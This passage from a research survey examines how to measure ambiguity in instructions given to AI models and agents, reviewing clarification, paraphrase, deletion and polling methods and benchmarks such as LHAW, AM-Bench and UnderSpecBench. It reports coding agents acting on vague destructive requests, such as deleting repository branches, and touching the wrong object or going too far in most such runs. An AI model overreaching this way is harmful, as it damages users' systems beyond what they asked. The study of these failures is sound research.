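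The simulated managers' answers depend on the one question the model asks. If it asks whether the manager means faster replies or happier customers, they will choose between those two and hardly ever mention fewer repeat contacts. The request "Find out whether the new returns policy worked" leaves eight choices open, and one question can cover only one of them. A question without options, such as "What would count as better?", would probably give a more accurate spread of answers.

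Alternatively, a model can write out the interpretations directly. *Disambiguate First Parse Later* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) does this for questions to databases. For example, "Return the rating of each hotel" could mean its stars, its guest reviews or both. One model lists every interpretation it can find. A second model, trained on examples of what such lists tend to leave out, adds any that are missing. A third translates each interpretation into a database query, and two interpretations count as the same if their queries return the same result.

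The table shows how often the system found every annotated interpretation of the ambiguous questions in two datasets, AmbiQT and AMBROSIA. Most of the ambiguity in AmbiQT comes from competing names for columns and tables. AMBROSIA is Saparina and Lapata's own earlier dataset.

| Method | AmbiQT | AMBROSIA |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a model directly for all the queries | 12.3% | 0.9% |
| Listing interpretations first | 26.0% | 16.9% |
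| Listing them, then adding missing ones | 53.2% | 18.8% |

Writing out the interpretations first helped a lot. The second model doubled coverage on AmbiQT, which supplied its training examples, but added only two points on AMBROSIA. Many of the misses came from translating interpretations into queries, since even human-written interpretations led to a complete set of queries only 49% of the time. The models that listed interpretations had just 8 billion parameters, so current models should do better. Saparina and Lapata found that models favour certain readings and leave out others. A list that one model writes in one go is more like a single annotator's list than a poll, and it shares the weakness that every entry counts equally.

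### Measuring spread without groups

All these methods need an equivalence rule. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Volume*, avoid one by measuring distance. A model writes 20 rewordings of a query. Embedding software turns each rewording into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. After scaling the vectors to length 1 and reducing them to ten dimensions, Li and colleagues arrange them as the columns of a matrix $V$ and compute

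$$\ln \det\left(V^{\top}V + \epsilon I\right)$$

The determinant of $V^{\top}V$ is the squared volume of the box whose edges are the vectors. For two vectors of length 1 with similarity $s$ (the cosine of the angle between them), it is $1 - s^2$. A similarity of 0.9 gives 0.19 and one of 0.5 gives 0.75, so rewordings whose vectors point in different directions score higher. Twenty vectors in ten dimensions always enclose zero volume, so the small constant $\epsilon$ is needed to keep the logarithm finite.

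The method needs no answers to the query and works for any text, but its results are barely better than chance. On two sets of queries, half of them ambiguous, it classified 58.0% and 55.7% correctly. The best results from asking ChatGPT were 57.3% and 54.9%, and entropy computed over groups of the same rewordings got 50.2% and 51.4%. Li and colleagues also report F1 scores of 69.1% and 67.6%, only slightly above the 66.7% that calling every query ambiguous would score. They used 100 labelled queries to help choose the threshold.

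A likely reason is that a paraphrase can preserve an ambiguity. A model could reword the manager's message as "Has our customer support improved since last quarter?" or "Is support doing better?", both of which leave open what "better" means. A poll of human readers has the same problem when they copy the ambiguous word into their restatements. Conversely, a clear request may have many paraphrases that differ widely.

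### Tracing ambiguity to particular words

Hou and colleagues' formula gives the manager a single score for her message. Lee, Yoon and Lee's method, ShaQ, extends the formula to show her which part to rewrite. One model marks the ambiguous phrases in a request, and another writes possible meanings for each phrase. A third answers the request under every combination of meanings, and a fourth sorts the answers into one common set of groups. ShaQ then divides the ambiguity among the phrases using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint payoff fairly.

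Let $v(A)$ be the entropy that clarifying the phrases in $A$ removes. With two phrases, the first one's share is

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,v(\{1\}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\big]$$

This averages what clarifying the phrase achieves alone and what it adds once the other phrase is clear. Suppose the manager had asked, "Is our customer support better than before?" "Better" could refer to reply times or satisfaction, and "before" to the previous quarter or the same quarter a year ago. With the figures from the annotator's example, the answer is yes for reply times against the previous quarter and for satisfaction against a year ago, and no for the other two combinations. Clarifying either phrase alone leaves an even split between yes and no, so it removes none of the uncertainty about the answer. Clarifying both removes all 0.69 nats, and each phrase gets half, about 0.35.

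The Shapley shares always sum to the total ambiguity, which equals Hou and colleagues' measure when both methods use the same clarifications. A simpler method would measure how much ambiguity each phrase adds once the other is clear, but it would credit each phrase with the full 0.69, so the two credits would sum to twice the total.

With GPT-4 on Min and colleagues' questions, ShaQ reached an AUROC of 65.8%, compared with 60.9% for the best rival. The gap was far larger with GPT-5.4-mini on Liu and colleagues' sentence pairs, at 77.7% to 59.3%. But with GPT-5.4-mini on Min and colleagues' questions, Hou and colleagues' method scored slightly higher than ShaQ, 64.6% to 63.6%. Lee and colleagues also had a model play a user who rewrites unclear questions using each method's feedback. The simulated user changed 5.5 words on average with ShaQ's feedback and 6.5 with a plain semantic-entropy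 score. The rewriting lowered the entropy of the answers only slightly in both cases, by 0.04 and 0.03.

In a simulated medical interview, ShaQ identified a patient's phrase "pretty dark" as ambiguous, and the doctor next asked whether there was blood in the phlegm. This is a chosen example, but it shows how the method can trace an ambiguity to a specific phrase. The method is less informative when no phrase corresponds to the missing detail. The manager's original message never mentions a comparison period, so ShaQ would have to attribute that ambiguity to "got better", along with the ambiguity between reply times and satisfaction.

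The number of combinations also grows quickly. A request with eight ambiguous phrases, each with two meanings, has 256 combinations. Collecting ten answers for each would take 2,560 attempts at the task.

### Sampling before there is any work to check

Most of these methods need the model to produce an output, but none needs anyone to judge it, except for SpecFix's comparison with worked examples.

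| Method | What the model writes | Needs attempts at the task? | When two samples count as the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClarifyGPT, SpecFix | Programs | Yes | Their outputs match on the test inputs |
| Shi and colleagues | Lists of answers | Yes | The answers have the same wording |
| Hou and colleagues | Clarifications, then answers | Yes | A model puts the answers in one group |
| ShaQ | Meanings of phrases, then answers | Yes | A model puts the answers in one group |
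| Saparina and Lapata | Interpretations, then queries | Only to remove duplicates | The queries return the same result |
| INTENT-SIM | A question, then a user's replies | No | A model finds that the replies agree |
| Semantic Volume | Paraphrases | No | No rule, since it measures distance |

Requiring models to attempt the task adds little work when the task is a short program. For the manager's request, each attempt would require the company's data and a lot of analysis, and comparing twenty finished reports would require the kind of judgment that is supposed to come after the measurement. Sampling restatements of the request makes more sense there, and researchers can give models the same instructions they give human readers.

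It is still unclear whether the models' shares would match people's. The benchmarks record which readings annotators found, or sometimes only whether there was more than one, but not how many people hold each reading. A high AUROC therefore can't show that a reading with 45% of the samples would also have 45% of the readers. A researcher could test this by polling people on a few dozen of the study's tasks and comparing the two sets of shares before relying on models for the rest.

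Even then, the samples from the model that will do the work deserve their own column. If $m_i$ is the share of its samples with reading $i$, and $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the shares of overseers and experts, the chance that all three agree is

$$\sum_i m_i\, p_i\, q_i$$

In the earlier example, 80% of the overseers but only 20% of the experts took "better" to mean faster replies, and the rest took it to mean higher satisfaction. If every model sample treats "better" as faster replies, an overseer, an expert and a model sample all agree only 16% of the time.

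## The view that missing information should be created, not estimated

Polls, annotators' lists and model samples are all ways of estimating what an instruction leaves open. A researcher who deletes part of a clear task already knows what is missing. Suppose the manager had asked, "Was our median time to first reply lower last quarter than in the same quarter a year earlier?" If a researcher deletes the last eight words, the question lacks a comparison period, and the researcher knows this without collecting twenty restatements.

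The two versions also make a fair comparison because both need the same data and about the same analysis. If analysts or models do worse on the shorter one, the difficulty of the work is unlikely to be the reason. The researcher can also simulate a user who knows exactly what was deleted and can supply it to a model that asks. None of this requires counting every reading, which is infeasible for long tasks.

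### Deleting details from long tasks

In February 2026, Pu and colleagues published LHAW, a four-step method for testing whether AI agents (models that use software tools over many steps) notice when a long task lacks information they need.

1. The researchers choose tasks that agents can already do, so that a later failure is more likely to come from the deletion than from a lack of skill.
2. A model, Gemini 3 Flash, marks the pieces of information in each task. It sorts them into goals (what to produce), constraints (limits and methods), inputs (where the data are) and context.
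3. The same model rewrites the task without one or two of those pieces.
4. Agents attempt the rewritten task several times, and the researchers compare how the attempts end.

In the second step, the model also rates from 0 to 1 how much harm a wrong value would do (criticality) and how easily an agent could recover the right one (guessability). The priority for deletion is criticality × (1 − guessability). An output filename that nobody could guess scores 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, while an essential input file that an agent could find by searching a folder scores 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5.

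The fourth step checks those ratings against what agents do. Pu and colleagues call a deletion outcome-critical if every attempt fails, benign if every attempt succeeds, and divergent if some succeed and the attempts end differently. If all the attempts fail in the same way, Gemini 3 Flash also judges whether the agents completed a different but valid task. The researchers discard such cases. For example, cutting the age range from "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" leaves a clear request for all users. Of 233 rewritten tasks set in a simulated software company, 146 were outcome-critical, 54 were divergent, 15 were benign, and 18 had become new tasks.

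The final collection has 285 rewritten tasks from three benchmarks. The table shows how often agents succeeded in at least one of three attempts, averaged over the models tested.

| Benchmark | Full task | Details removed | Details removed, but the agent can ask a simulated user |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas (using several online tools) | 96% | 44% | 73% |
| TheAgentCompany (office work) | 66% | 30% | 37% |
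| SWE-Bench Pro (repairing software) | 91% | 73% | 79% |

The deletions clearly lowered performance, and the simulated user's answers recovered some of the loss. But the researchers chose the mix of outcome-critical, divergent and benign deletions, so the drops don't show how much a typical omission matters.

Three attempts are also few for sorting deletions into classes. By the earlier bound for samples that all agree, an agent that fails three times in a row could still have a success rate of up to 63%. The class also depends on the agent. On the SWE-Bench Pro tasks with outcome-critical deletions, GPT-5.2 solved none without asking, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45%. Pu and colleagues acknowledge that agents can sometimes recover a missing detail by exploring the files.

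### Missing or merely vague

LHAW can also replace a detail with vague wording instead of deleting it. On the simulated company's tasks, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 29.6% of the time when the detail was deleted and 19.2% when it was replaced with a phrase like "the file". Pu and colleagues suggest that an agent may notice a gap and ask about it, but often makes a confident wrong guess when the wording is vague.

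Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) systematically separate ambiguous information from missing information in *AM-BENCH*. They adapted 48 computer tasks and wrote six weaker versions of each, in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. They ran five models in each of four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work), for 20,160 runs in all. The evaluators judged every version against the full task, checking separately whether the agent finished the work and whether it kept to the rules.

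| Version | Finished | Kept to the rules | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full task | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

In AM-Bench, missing information did more harm than ambiguity every time, the opposite of the LHAW result. This is probably because AM-Bench's "missing" versions lose more information. The instructions for creating them call for removing leftover clues too, including those in the descriptions of the agent's tools, while the ambiguous versions keep several plausible alternatives. So "missing" and "ambiguous" don't refer to fixed amounts of lost information that can be compared across studies.

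The zero in the last row doesn't measure the effect of deletion alone. In one scheduling task, the full version forbids opening protected profiles and validation packets. The version with missing constraints drops that rule, but it also adds a sentence encouraging the agent to use any validation material that appears useful, so an agent that follows the new instruction breaks the old rule.

Even so, every measure based on variety would probably miss the kind of omission in that row. The agents finished the work as often as they did with the full task and had little reason to suspect that a rule was missing. Huang and colleagues estimate that answering all the agents' questions would raise success only from 0% to 3.2% in this case, compared with a rise from 12.5% to 36.6% when a goal is missing. Twenty people who read the scheduling request would probably also agree about what it asks for.

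### Varying one instruction by degrees

Deleting information from a task usually gives a researcher two versions to compare. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, instead built a graded series, UnderSpecBench. It has 69 families of tasks that involve running and maintaining software, such as deleting old branches of a code repository or rolling back a release. Each family is based on a documented incident, security flaw or tool behaviour.

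The instruction varies in how clear the intent is, how clearly it identifies the target, and how far the damage from a mistake would spread (the blast radius). The target ranges from a unique name to a phrase like "the old one" that matches several objects. Intent and target have four levels each and blast radius has two, which gives 32 versions of each task and 2,208 prompts in all. The files, tools and correct action stay the same across all versions of a task, and a program checks what the agent changed.

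Agents often acted on vague instructions. The table covers only those runs and shows how often the agents performed the intended action on the right object without overreaching.

| Axis | Clearest or safest level | Vaguest or riskiest level |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 67.9% | 8.6% |
| Intent | 50.9% | 29.4% |
| Blast radius | 42.4% | 43.0% |

Across the five combinations of agent and model, the agent touched the wrong object or went too far in 56% to 68% of the runs where it acted. That is 27% to 46% of all runs, including those where the agent stopped or asked a question.

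The target axis comes closest to controlling the number of readings. If a repository has five old branches, "delete the old one" has five readings that anyone can list. Blast radius doesn't control that number, because moving a task from a test system to a live one makes a mistake more harmful without making the words less clear.

### Why missing requirements are not readings

*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence against measuring ambiguity by the number of requirements researchers delete from a prompt. The researchers drew up 60 plausible requirements, 20 each for explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. Each prompt in their main experiment stated ten of its task's requirements and omitted the other ten. They then checked how often three models met the omitted requirements anyway.

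In 41.1% of cases, the model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. In these cases, the requirement is missing from the prompt, but the model has only one plausible interpretation of the prompt. The model met the requirement this reliably for 70.7% of requirements about format, such as opening with a summary, but only 22.9% of those that apply in special circumstances, such as a warning about the weather. The models tested are old, and current ones probably guess more of the unstated requirements.

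A model can also settle on one reading and be wrong every time, as in AM-Bench, where agents were nearly always wrong about the missing rules. An omission adds to the variety of readings only when readers fill it in differently. Ten missing yes-or-no requirements could leave 1,024 readings, but only 64 if all readers fill in four of them the same way.

These defaults are also fragile. From one model version to the next, compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. After one update to GPT-4o, outputs became 48% less likely to be easy to skim. Compliance with unstated requirements varied more than twice as much between prompts as compliance with stated ones. The live readings can therefore change while the number of missing requirements stays the same.

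A spreadsheet task in LHAW shows how much the effects of deleting details can differ. The original asks for sky-blue headers, with a colour code, and for horizontally centred values. Without the header colour, the agent may choose any of about 16.8 million standard screen colours, though if the requester doesn't care about the shade, that range is just open-endedness. Deleting the centring instruction leaves "Make sure all cell values are in their cells", which asks for nothing. In another task, the researchers deleted the instruction to calculate each employee's total earnings, but most readers could still tell what to calculate because the task asks for a payroll file with a column headed "Total Earnings".

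It is also unclear what counts as one requirement. "Median time to first reply" could be one requirement or three, since someone might instead choose the mean, the time to resolution, or every reply. Yang and colleagues accept that a task has no fixed set of requirements, because developers have different priorities. So a count of missing requirements depends on how someone divided the original into requirements, much as a count of readings depends on the equivalence rule.

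The harm from a deletion doesn't measure how many plausible interpretations the task then admits. LHAW records each attempt's outcome as a list of passed and failed checkpoints, so a report on satisfaction and a report on cost would look identical if both failed every check on reply times. Three attempts also can't reveal more than three outcomes. Omission sometimes even helps, and *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) classifies 54 instances in which Claude Sonnet 4 failed a programming problem with the full wording and passed with a less precise one.

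Defenders of controlled removal can accept all this. They know what they removed, but they still have to measure how many interpretations this added, which they can do by polling people on the task with and without the removed information.

### Whether deletions resemble real vagueness

Real people rarely write a complete instruction and then remove parts of it. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared artificially vague reports of software problems with reports that earlier annotators had found unclear as written. GPT-4o produced the artificial ones by summarising 500 well-specified reports so briefly that an agent shouldn't be able to fix the problem from the summary alone. On average, the summaries kept about 18% of the original words.

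The naturally unclear reports contained more code, error messages, steps for reproducing the problem, links and half-finished thoughts than the summaries did. People who leave out something important evidently still include plenty else, some of it useful. A few real reports were as bare as the summaries, including one that only asked for a way to print a certain mathematical function as plain text.

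Vijayvargiya and colleagues still ran their experiments on the summaries, because nobody has a verified complete version of the naturally unclear reports. Without one, they couldn't tell whether a model improved because it had learned the missing facts or for some other reason. The method's basic trade-off is that nobody knows for certain what is missing from the tasks with the most realistic gaps.

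Researchers can narrow the difference by copying the kinds of omission that people make. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) logged two weeks of questions that three junior researchers asked an AI research assistant. In 176 cases, the final version of a question included information missing from the first. The additions mostly concerned scope (45%), technical terms (37%) and preferences about the answer (33%), with some questions in more than one group. The team then had a model remove the same kinds of information from complete questions. GPT-4o distinguished the resulting questions from the humans' own first versions with 58% accuracy in one test and 54% in another, little better than guessing.

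That is encouraging, but three people are a small sample, and human judges might have done better than GPT-4o. The researchers also reworded their questions after seeing an answer, so some additions may be preferences they formed only then. Even so, the study shows that the method can extend to long written reports. Answers to the vaguer questions met fewer of the original requirements, but their citations were about as reliable.

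Style can be adjusted separately from content. *RealSWE* (2026) analyses 718 prompts that developers typed to coding agents and rewrites its test tasks in the most common style, as casual, confident commands. When a gap becomes apparent also matters. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) hides gaps and contradictions that agents may discover only after they have started work, so a poll of people who had read only the instruction would miss many of them. Models that succeed on 75% to 89% of its tasks with complete information succeed on only 4% to 24% when they must decide for themselves when to ask.

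### The original as the only right answer

One AM-Bench task asks for the number of lines in a file. Its ambiguous version asks the agent to "Pick a suitable summary of the workspace input file". A good paragraph about the file's contents would satisfy that request but fail the evaluation, because only the line count passes. A low score here means that agents rarely guess the original request, even if they read the new one correctly.

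Ji and colleagues acknowledge a milder version of the problem, which is that an agent may take a defensible action that their checks don't credit. LHAW's filter for new tasks removes some cases, but only those where all the attempts converge on the same alternative. If one agent produces a sensible paragraph and another a sensible table, both may count as failures. Pu and colleagues say they exclude tasks with several valid readings, yet they instruct the rewriting model to write prompts that an agent could reasonably interpret in more than one way.

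The best reply is that the original version represents a particular requester. A real manager who wants a summary with a specific number of lines, but asks only for a "suitable" one, will also be disappointed by a good paragraph. Researchers can therefore fairly measure how often agents recover her intent, as long as they don't treat each failure as a mistake. To study ambiguity itself, they can ignore the scores and use only the two versions of the text.

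### Supplying tests for the other measures

The method helps the other approaches mainly by supplying these pairs of texts. If a deletion removes something that people would fill in differently, a good poll, list or sampling method should score the altered version higher. Some researchers have already altered coding benchmarks this way to test semantic clustering. Comparing a task with its own altered version also avoids the problem that one task may be harder or less familiar than another.

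Researchers also need controls, which are changes to a task that should not affect a good measure's score. The payroll deletion is one, since the remaining text still gives the answer. Another is removing the age range from a request for users, so that it asks for all users. This changes the correct result, but the request is still clear. With UnderSpecBench, researchers can check that scores rise as the target becomes vaguer and stay roughly flat when only the blast radius changes.

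The summaries in Ambig-SWE are much shorter than the originals, so a measure could score well by detecting short text rather than missing information. A better test would replace a detail with a vague phrase of similar length, or cut an equal amount of irrelevant text from a control version.

Even with that advantage, checking whether a model asks for clarification worked badly on these summaries. Claude Sonnet 4 distinguished summaries from full reports 89% of the time when the instructions strongly encouraged questions, but 74% of the time when the instructions were neutral. Qwen 3 Coder never asked about either, so it scored 50%, the same as guessing.

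Deleting information from a task can show whether a score rises when it should, but not whether a score of 4.2 means 4.2 readings. To test that, researchers would also have to control the number of options. They could create otherwise identical repositories with two, four or eight old branches, each an equally plausible target, and ask for "the old one" to be deleted. An accurate measure of the effective number of readings should then return about two, four and eight, provided that the readers or models can see the repository.

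## Does variety among readings show that a task is ambiguous?

A measure based on variety can miss real ambiguity or flag a clear task as ambiguous, and researchers have documented both failures in language models. There is much less evidence on whether models and people interpret the same tasks in the same ways, which is the question that matters if model samples are to replace human readers.

### Missed ambiguity

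Richter and Papadakis tested whether unclear instructions make models' answers vary. They sampled up to 25 programs per task from Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, and grouped the programs by their outputs. The tasks came from three benchmarks of short Python problems whose descriptions other researchers had altered. MBPP had three altered versions. One made each description ambiguous, one left out a requirement, and one added a contradiction. HumanEval and LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, each had one altered version.

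On average, the unclear descriptions produced more variety. Richter and Papadakis measured inconsistency, the chance that two of a model's programs for the same task give different outputs on a random test input. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 2.79 times as high on the altered descriptions as on the originals. But many individual tasks produced no variety. The table shows how often all of a model's programs behaved alike, with 10 samples and with 25.

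| Altered benchmark | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4.1-mini | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, ambiguous | 60%, then 53% | 50%, then 44% | 73%, then 24% |
| MBPP, incomplete | 66%, then 60% | 56%, then 48% | 50%, then 43% |
| MBPP, contradictory | 65%, then 62% | 57%, then 50% | 57%, then 50% |
| HumanEval | 87%, then 82% | 76%, then 70% | 90%, then 43% |
| LiveCodeBench | 50%, then 43% | 53%, then 48% | 45%, then 43% |

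With ten samples, a researcher who relied on variety would have judged at least half of the altered MBPP tasks clear. Some of Qwen's uniform results were due to small sample size, since 15 more programs revealed a second behaviour on about half of the ambiguous MBPP tasks. The high figures for HumanEval are less surprising, because its descriptions include worked examples that partly compensate for the vague wording.

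Uniform samples can be harmless. In the earlier example, the task was to find the maximum value in a mixed list, and every program returned the largest number. Richter and Papadakis would call this collapse benign if the requester wants the largest number and detrimental if she wants the largest integer. The programs are the same in both cases, so nobody can tell from the samples alone which kind of collapse has occurred.

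Detrimental collapse affected 10% to 16% of the original MBPP tasks, depending on the model, and 23% to 55% of the altered ones. On LiveCodeBench, the rate was 18% to 32% with the original descriptions, and altering them hardly changed it. Many of those failures are probably shared mistakes on hard problems, so a consistently wrong program doesn't always mean that the model misread the task.

Larger samples and more randomness reduce detrimental collapse somewhat. On the original MBPP tasks, going from 5 samples to 25 cut GPT-4.1-mini's rate of detrimental collapse from 19.6% to 8.5%. Raising the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, from 0.2 to 1.0 cut it from 15.1% to 10.3%. On LiveCodeBench, the larger sample cut the rate from 52.2% to 26.4%, and the higher temperature cut it from 38.5% to 30.1%.

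Asking the user questions didn't solve the problem either. Richter and Papadakis had GPT-4.1-mini question a simulated user whenever its programs disagreed. On the ambiguous MBPP tasks, its pass rate rose from 36% to 51%, still far below the 76% it reached with the original descriptions. The share of tasks with detrimental collapse also rose, from 23% to 49%. The model could ask only about differences among its own programs, so if two wrong programs differed in an edge case, it asked about that edge case. Part of the increase in collapse is unavoidable, because any answer tends to make the programs more alike, whether or not it addresses the real gap in the task description.

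These results come from short functions and models released in 2025, and newer models could do better or worse. On factual questions, Tang and colleagues find that larger, more capable models tend to produce more of the valid answers. But *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) collected 50 translations of each ambiguous sentence from each model and found that training models to follow instructions tends to suppress alternative readings that models without that training keep.

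The artificial alterations are a bigger concern, because some may not have created a second reading that anyone would think of. In *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a similar benchmark, Orchid, with 1,304 programming tasks and four ambiguous versions of each. In one altered description, the task is to find "the product of the digits" of a number. They count multiplying only the odd digits as a possible interpretation, so 3526 would give 15 instead of 180. Experts checked this part of the benchmark, but few people who saw only the altered sentence would think of skipping the even digits, so a model that multiplies all the digits every time is responding correctly.

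So collapse shows that a model's samples can miss what the requester wants. It doesn't show that polling people would have worked better. Richter and Papadakis didn't poll any programmers, and twenty programmers might also have agreed on the largest number.

### False alarms

Models can also vary a great deal on a clear task. One HumanEval task asks for the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is none. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, had Qwen3.6-Flash translate this description into formal logic 30 times. Only five translations were correct. The most common wrong version, which appeared eight times, allowed −1 even when such a position existed. The task has one reading, but a count of different behaviours would have made it look highly ambiguous.

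A question with only one meaning can also have several correct answers. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) compares two questions. "What is the capital of Georgia?" can produce Tbilisi or Atlanta, depending on which Georgia the person means. "Where is the Colosseum?" can produce Rome, Italy or Europe, all of which are correct. Entropy over the answers could be the same for both questions, although only the first needs clarifying.

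Under a proposed conflict criterion, a question is ambiguous if its valid answers can't all be true under a single interpretation. The criterion has been applied to 4,703 questions in QUIREQA, a dataset with four classes.

| Class | Example | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous on the surface | "what is the" | 1,512 |
| Ambiguous to someone who knows the subject | "What is the capital of Georgia?" | 737 |
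| Clear, with a limited set of answers | "Where is the Colosseum?" | 1,458 |
| Clear, with an open set of answers | "How should I organize my desk?" | 996 |

The annotators assigned two answers to the same interpretation if a single response could include both without making either "incorrect, irrelevant, or misleading". Such answers included items on a list, such as a film's several locations, descriptions of the same thing that differed in precision, and different aspects of one thing, such as the band and the singer for a question about who sings a song. Two annotators who independently classified 150 questions agreed on 88% of them.

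Part of QUIREQA comes from the Google questions that Min and colleagues annotated. Lee and colleagues reclassified 206 of those questions from ambiguous to clear and 15 from clear to ambiguous. One of the 206 was about the location of the oldest bristlecone pine, and its recorded answers were a peak, a state and a country. By the published totals, about 605 of the questions Lee and colleagues kept were originally labeled ambiguous, so roughly a third lost that label. If a detector scores poorly against the old labels, some of its apparent errors may therefore have been correct.

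The ARCHIVE detector first uses a small classifier to pick out malformed questions. For each remaining question, it collects ten answers from a language model, and a second model labels whether each answer implies, contradicts or is neutral towards each of the others. A final classifier uses these labels and the question's wording to classify the question.

When Qwen2.5-14B answered factual questions without background documents, ARCHIVE had an F1 score of 61.3% for ambiguous questions and 85.7% for clear ones. Entropy scored 49.7% and 2.4%, almost the same as a method that called every question ambiguous would score.

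That comparison exaggerates the benefit of checking for conflict, because ARCHIVE learned from thousands of questions labelled by the same criterion and the entropy method had no such training. On a separate set of 1,000 questions, half of them made ambiguous by GPT-4o, ARCHIVE scored 79.2% and 69.0%, compared with 71.1% and 59.7% for INTENT-SIM, the simulated-user method. The check for contradictions also adds little. On the full QUIREQA test, with background documents where available, ARCHIVE scored 89.1% on ambiguous questions. A version that ignored the relations between answers and used only the question's wording scored 87.6%, so the classifier can evidently learn a lot from how ambiguous questions are typically worded.

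### When compatible reports answer different requests

The conflict criterion works well for short factual answers, but it is much harder to apply to a report. Suppose the company's reply times and customer satisfaction both fell last quarter. One analyst sends the manager a report on the faster replies, and another sends one on the unhappier customers. Both reports can be entirely true, and one longer report could combine them, so her request looks clear under the rule about aspects of one thing. If each analyst had answered only yes or no, the answers would conflict and the request would count as ambiguous. The criterion's result therefore depends on how detailed the answers are.

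A request for a plan to improve customer support is harder to classify. The company could carry out both a plan for faster replies and a plan for happier customers at the same time, so the request resembles the one about organising a desk. But a manager who cares only about satisfaction would send back the plan for faster replies.

The criterion might still work here because the annotators' rule includes the word "irrelevant", and a plan for faster replies is irrelevant to someone who wants happier customers. But annotators would then need to know what the manager wants, which they can't learn from the plans, before they could decide whether two plans conflict.

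The criterion also leaves out latent ambiguity, where different readings happen to give the same answer. Lee and colleagues reasonably excluded such questions because an assistant can answer them without asking for clarification. Researchers planning an oversight study can't do the same, because they usually don't know yet whether the manager's figures will all support the same conclusion. The dataset also excludes questions that depend on who is asking, such as "What's my IP address?", even though much ordinary office work does depend on who is asking.

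For open-ended work, it makes more sense to look for conflict between the conditions for accepting a result. Researchers can give someone one reading of the request, briefly describe a result that fits another reading, and ask whether the requester would accept it. A person told that the manager means satisfaction would reject even an accurate report on reply times, while a person told that any tidy desk will do would accept both drawers and shelves. This test keeps Lee and colleagues' distinction between harmless variety and ambiguity, but it doesn't require contradictory results or finished work.

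### Do models read tasks as people do?

If models tend to make the same assumptions as people, their samples could still be useful despite both kinds of error. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi et al., 2026) compared three models with people who had done nearly the same block-building task in an earlier experiment. Each builder followed 20 instructions from each of two speakers. Twelve of each speaker's 20 instructions omitted a colour or a number of blocks, as in "stack two blocks" straight after an instruction about blue ones, where the natural assumption is that the new blocks are blue too. That kind of assumption was always right with one speaker, Pragmatic Pia, but wrong for eight of the twelve incomplete instructions from the other, Literal Lisa. Builders saw the intended structure after every attempt.

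People make this assumption without being prompted, and so did the models. With Pia, GPT-5.1 made it 98% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 92% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 89%. This case best supports using samples in place of readers, because the models filled the gap much as people do. But since the samples mostly agree, measuring their variety would not reveal that anything was missing.

The builders diverged after gaining experience with Lisa. Claude still made the usual assumption 92% of the time, while GPT-5.1 dropped to 79% and Gemini to 70%. Some people started to guess, and others kept making the usual assumption but reported less confidence in it. A poll that records only the chosen reading would miss the second group's doubts, so polls should probably also measure readers' confidence.

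In another version of the experiment, the models could accept a small penalty to ask a question, and they differed from one another and from people in how often they asked. GPT-5.1 asked almost no questions. Gemini asked about nearly every incomplete instruction, whoever had written it, and Claude asked 8.5 questions per block of 20 instructions with Pia and 9.5 with Lisa. People who asked at least one question did so on 28% of instructions with Pia and 37% with Lisa, although they got no replies. The comparison is rough, because people built with pictures of blocks while models wrote coordinates, and the researchers had dropped two other models whose confidence never varied.

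The study doesn't compare how people and models divide among the readings of the same sentence. *Zero and Few-shot Semantic Parsing with Ambiguous Inputs* (2023) did so on a small scale. Three annotators interpreted 80 ambiguous sentences, and all three agreed on only 42. The model CodeGen-16B usually gave more probability to the reading the annotators favored. But the annotators' preferences changed with the words in the sentence, while the model's mostly didn't. It seems to have learned to prefer one reading for a type of sentence, regardless of what made sense in each case. That model is very old now, and somebody should repeat the comparison with current ones.

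Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, provide the largest comparison. They took 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. Thirteen models and the three researchers used the same written rules to judge whether each text fitted a category, such as negative campaigning. For each text, the researchers calculated the chance that two models picked at random, with repeats allowed, would disagree. The maximum possible value is 0.5.

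| Studies | Model disagreement when people agreed | When people split |
|---|---|---|
| Where people agreed more overall | 0.075 | 0.250 |
| Where people agreed less overall | 0.085 | 0.239 |

Models disagreed about three times as often on the texts that divided people. Clearer rules for one study raised agreement among the three people from 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance, and brought most of the recent models closer to the people's judgments. In a separate test, 165 crowd workers disagreed more on the texts that divided the models. This is good evidence that people and models find many of the same texts ambiguous. But making a yes-or-no judgment about a text is very different from working out what a manager wants, because the possible answers were already supplied.

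Nakamura and colleagues also report that recent models agree with people about as often as people agree with each other, but a model can do this without having the same mix of readings. Suppose a model gives the most popular reading of the manager's request, "faster replies", in every sample. It matches a random one of the twenty readers 45% of the time, while two of those readers match each other only 26% of the time. The disagreement between models is therefore more informative here than their agreement with people.

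### Mixing models and asking for readings

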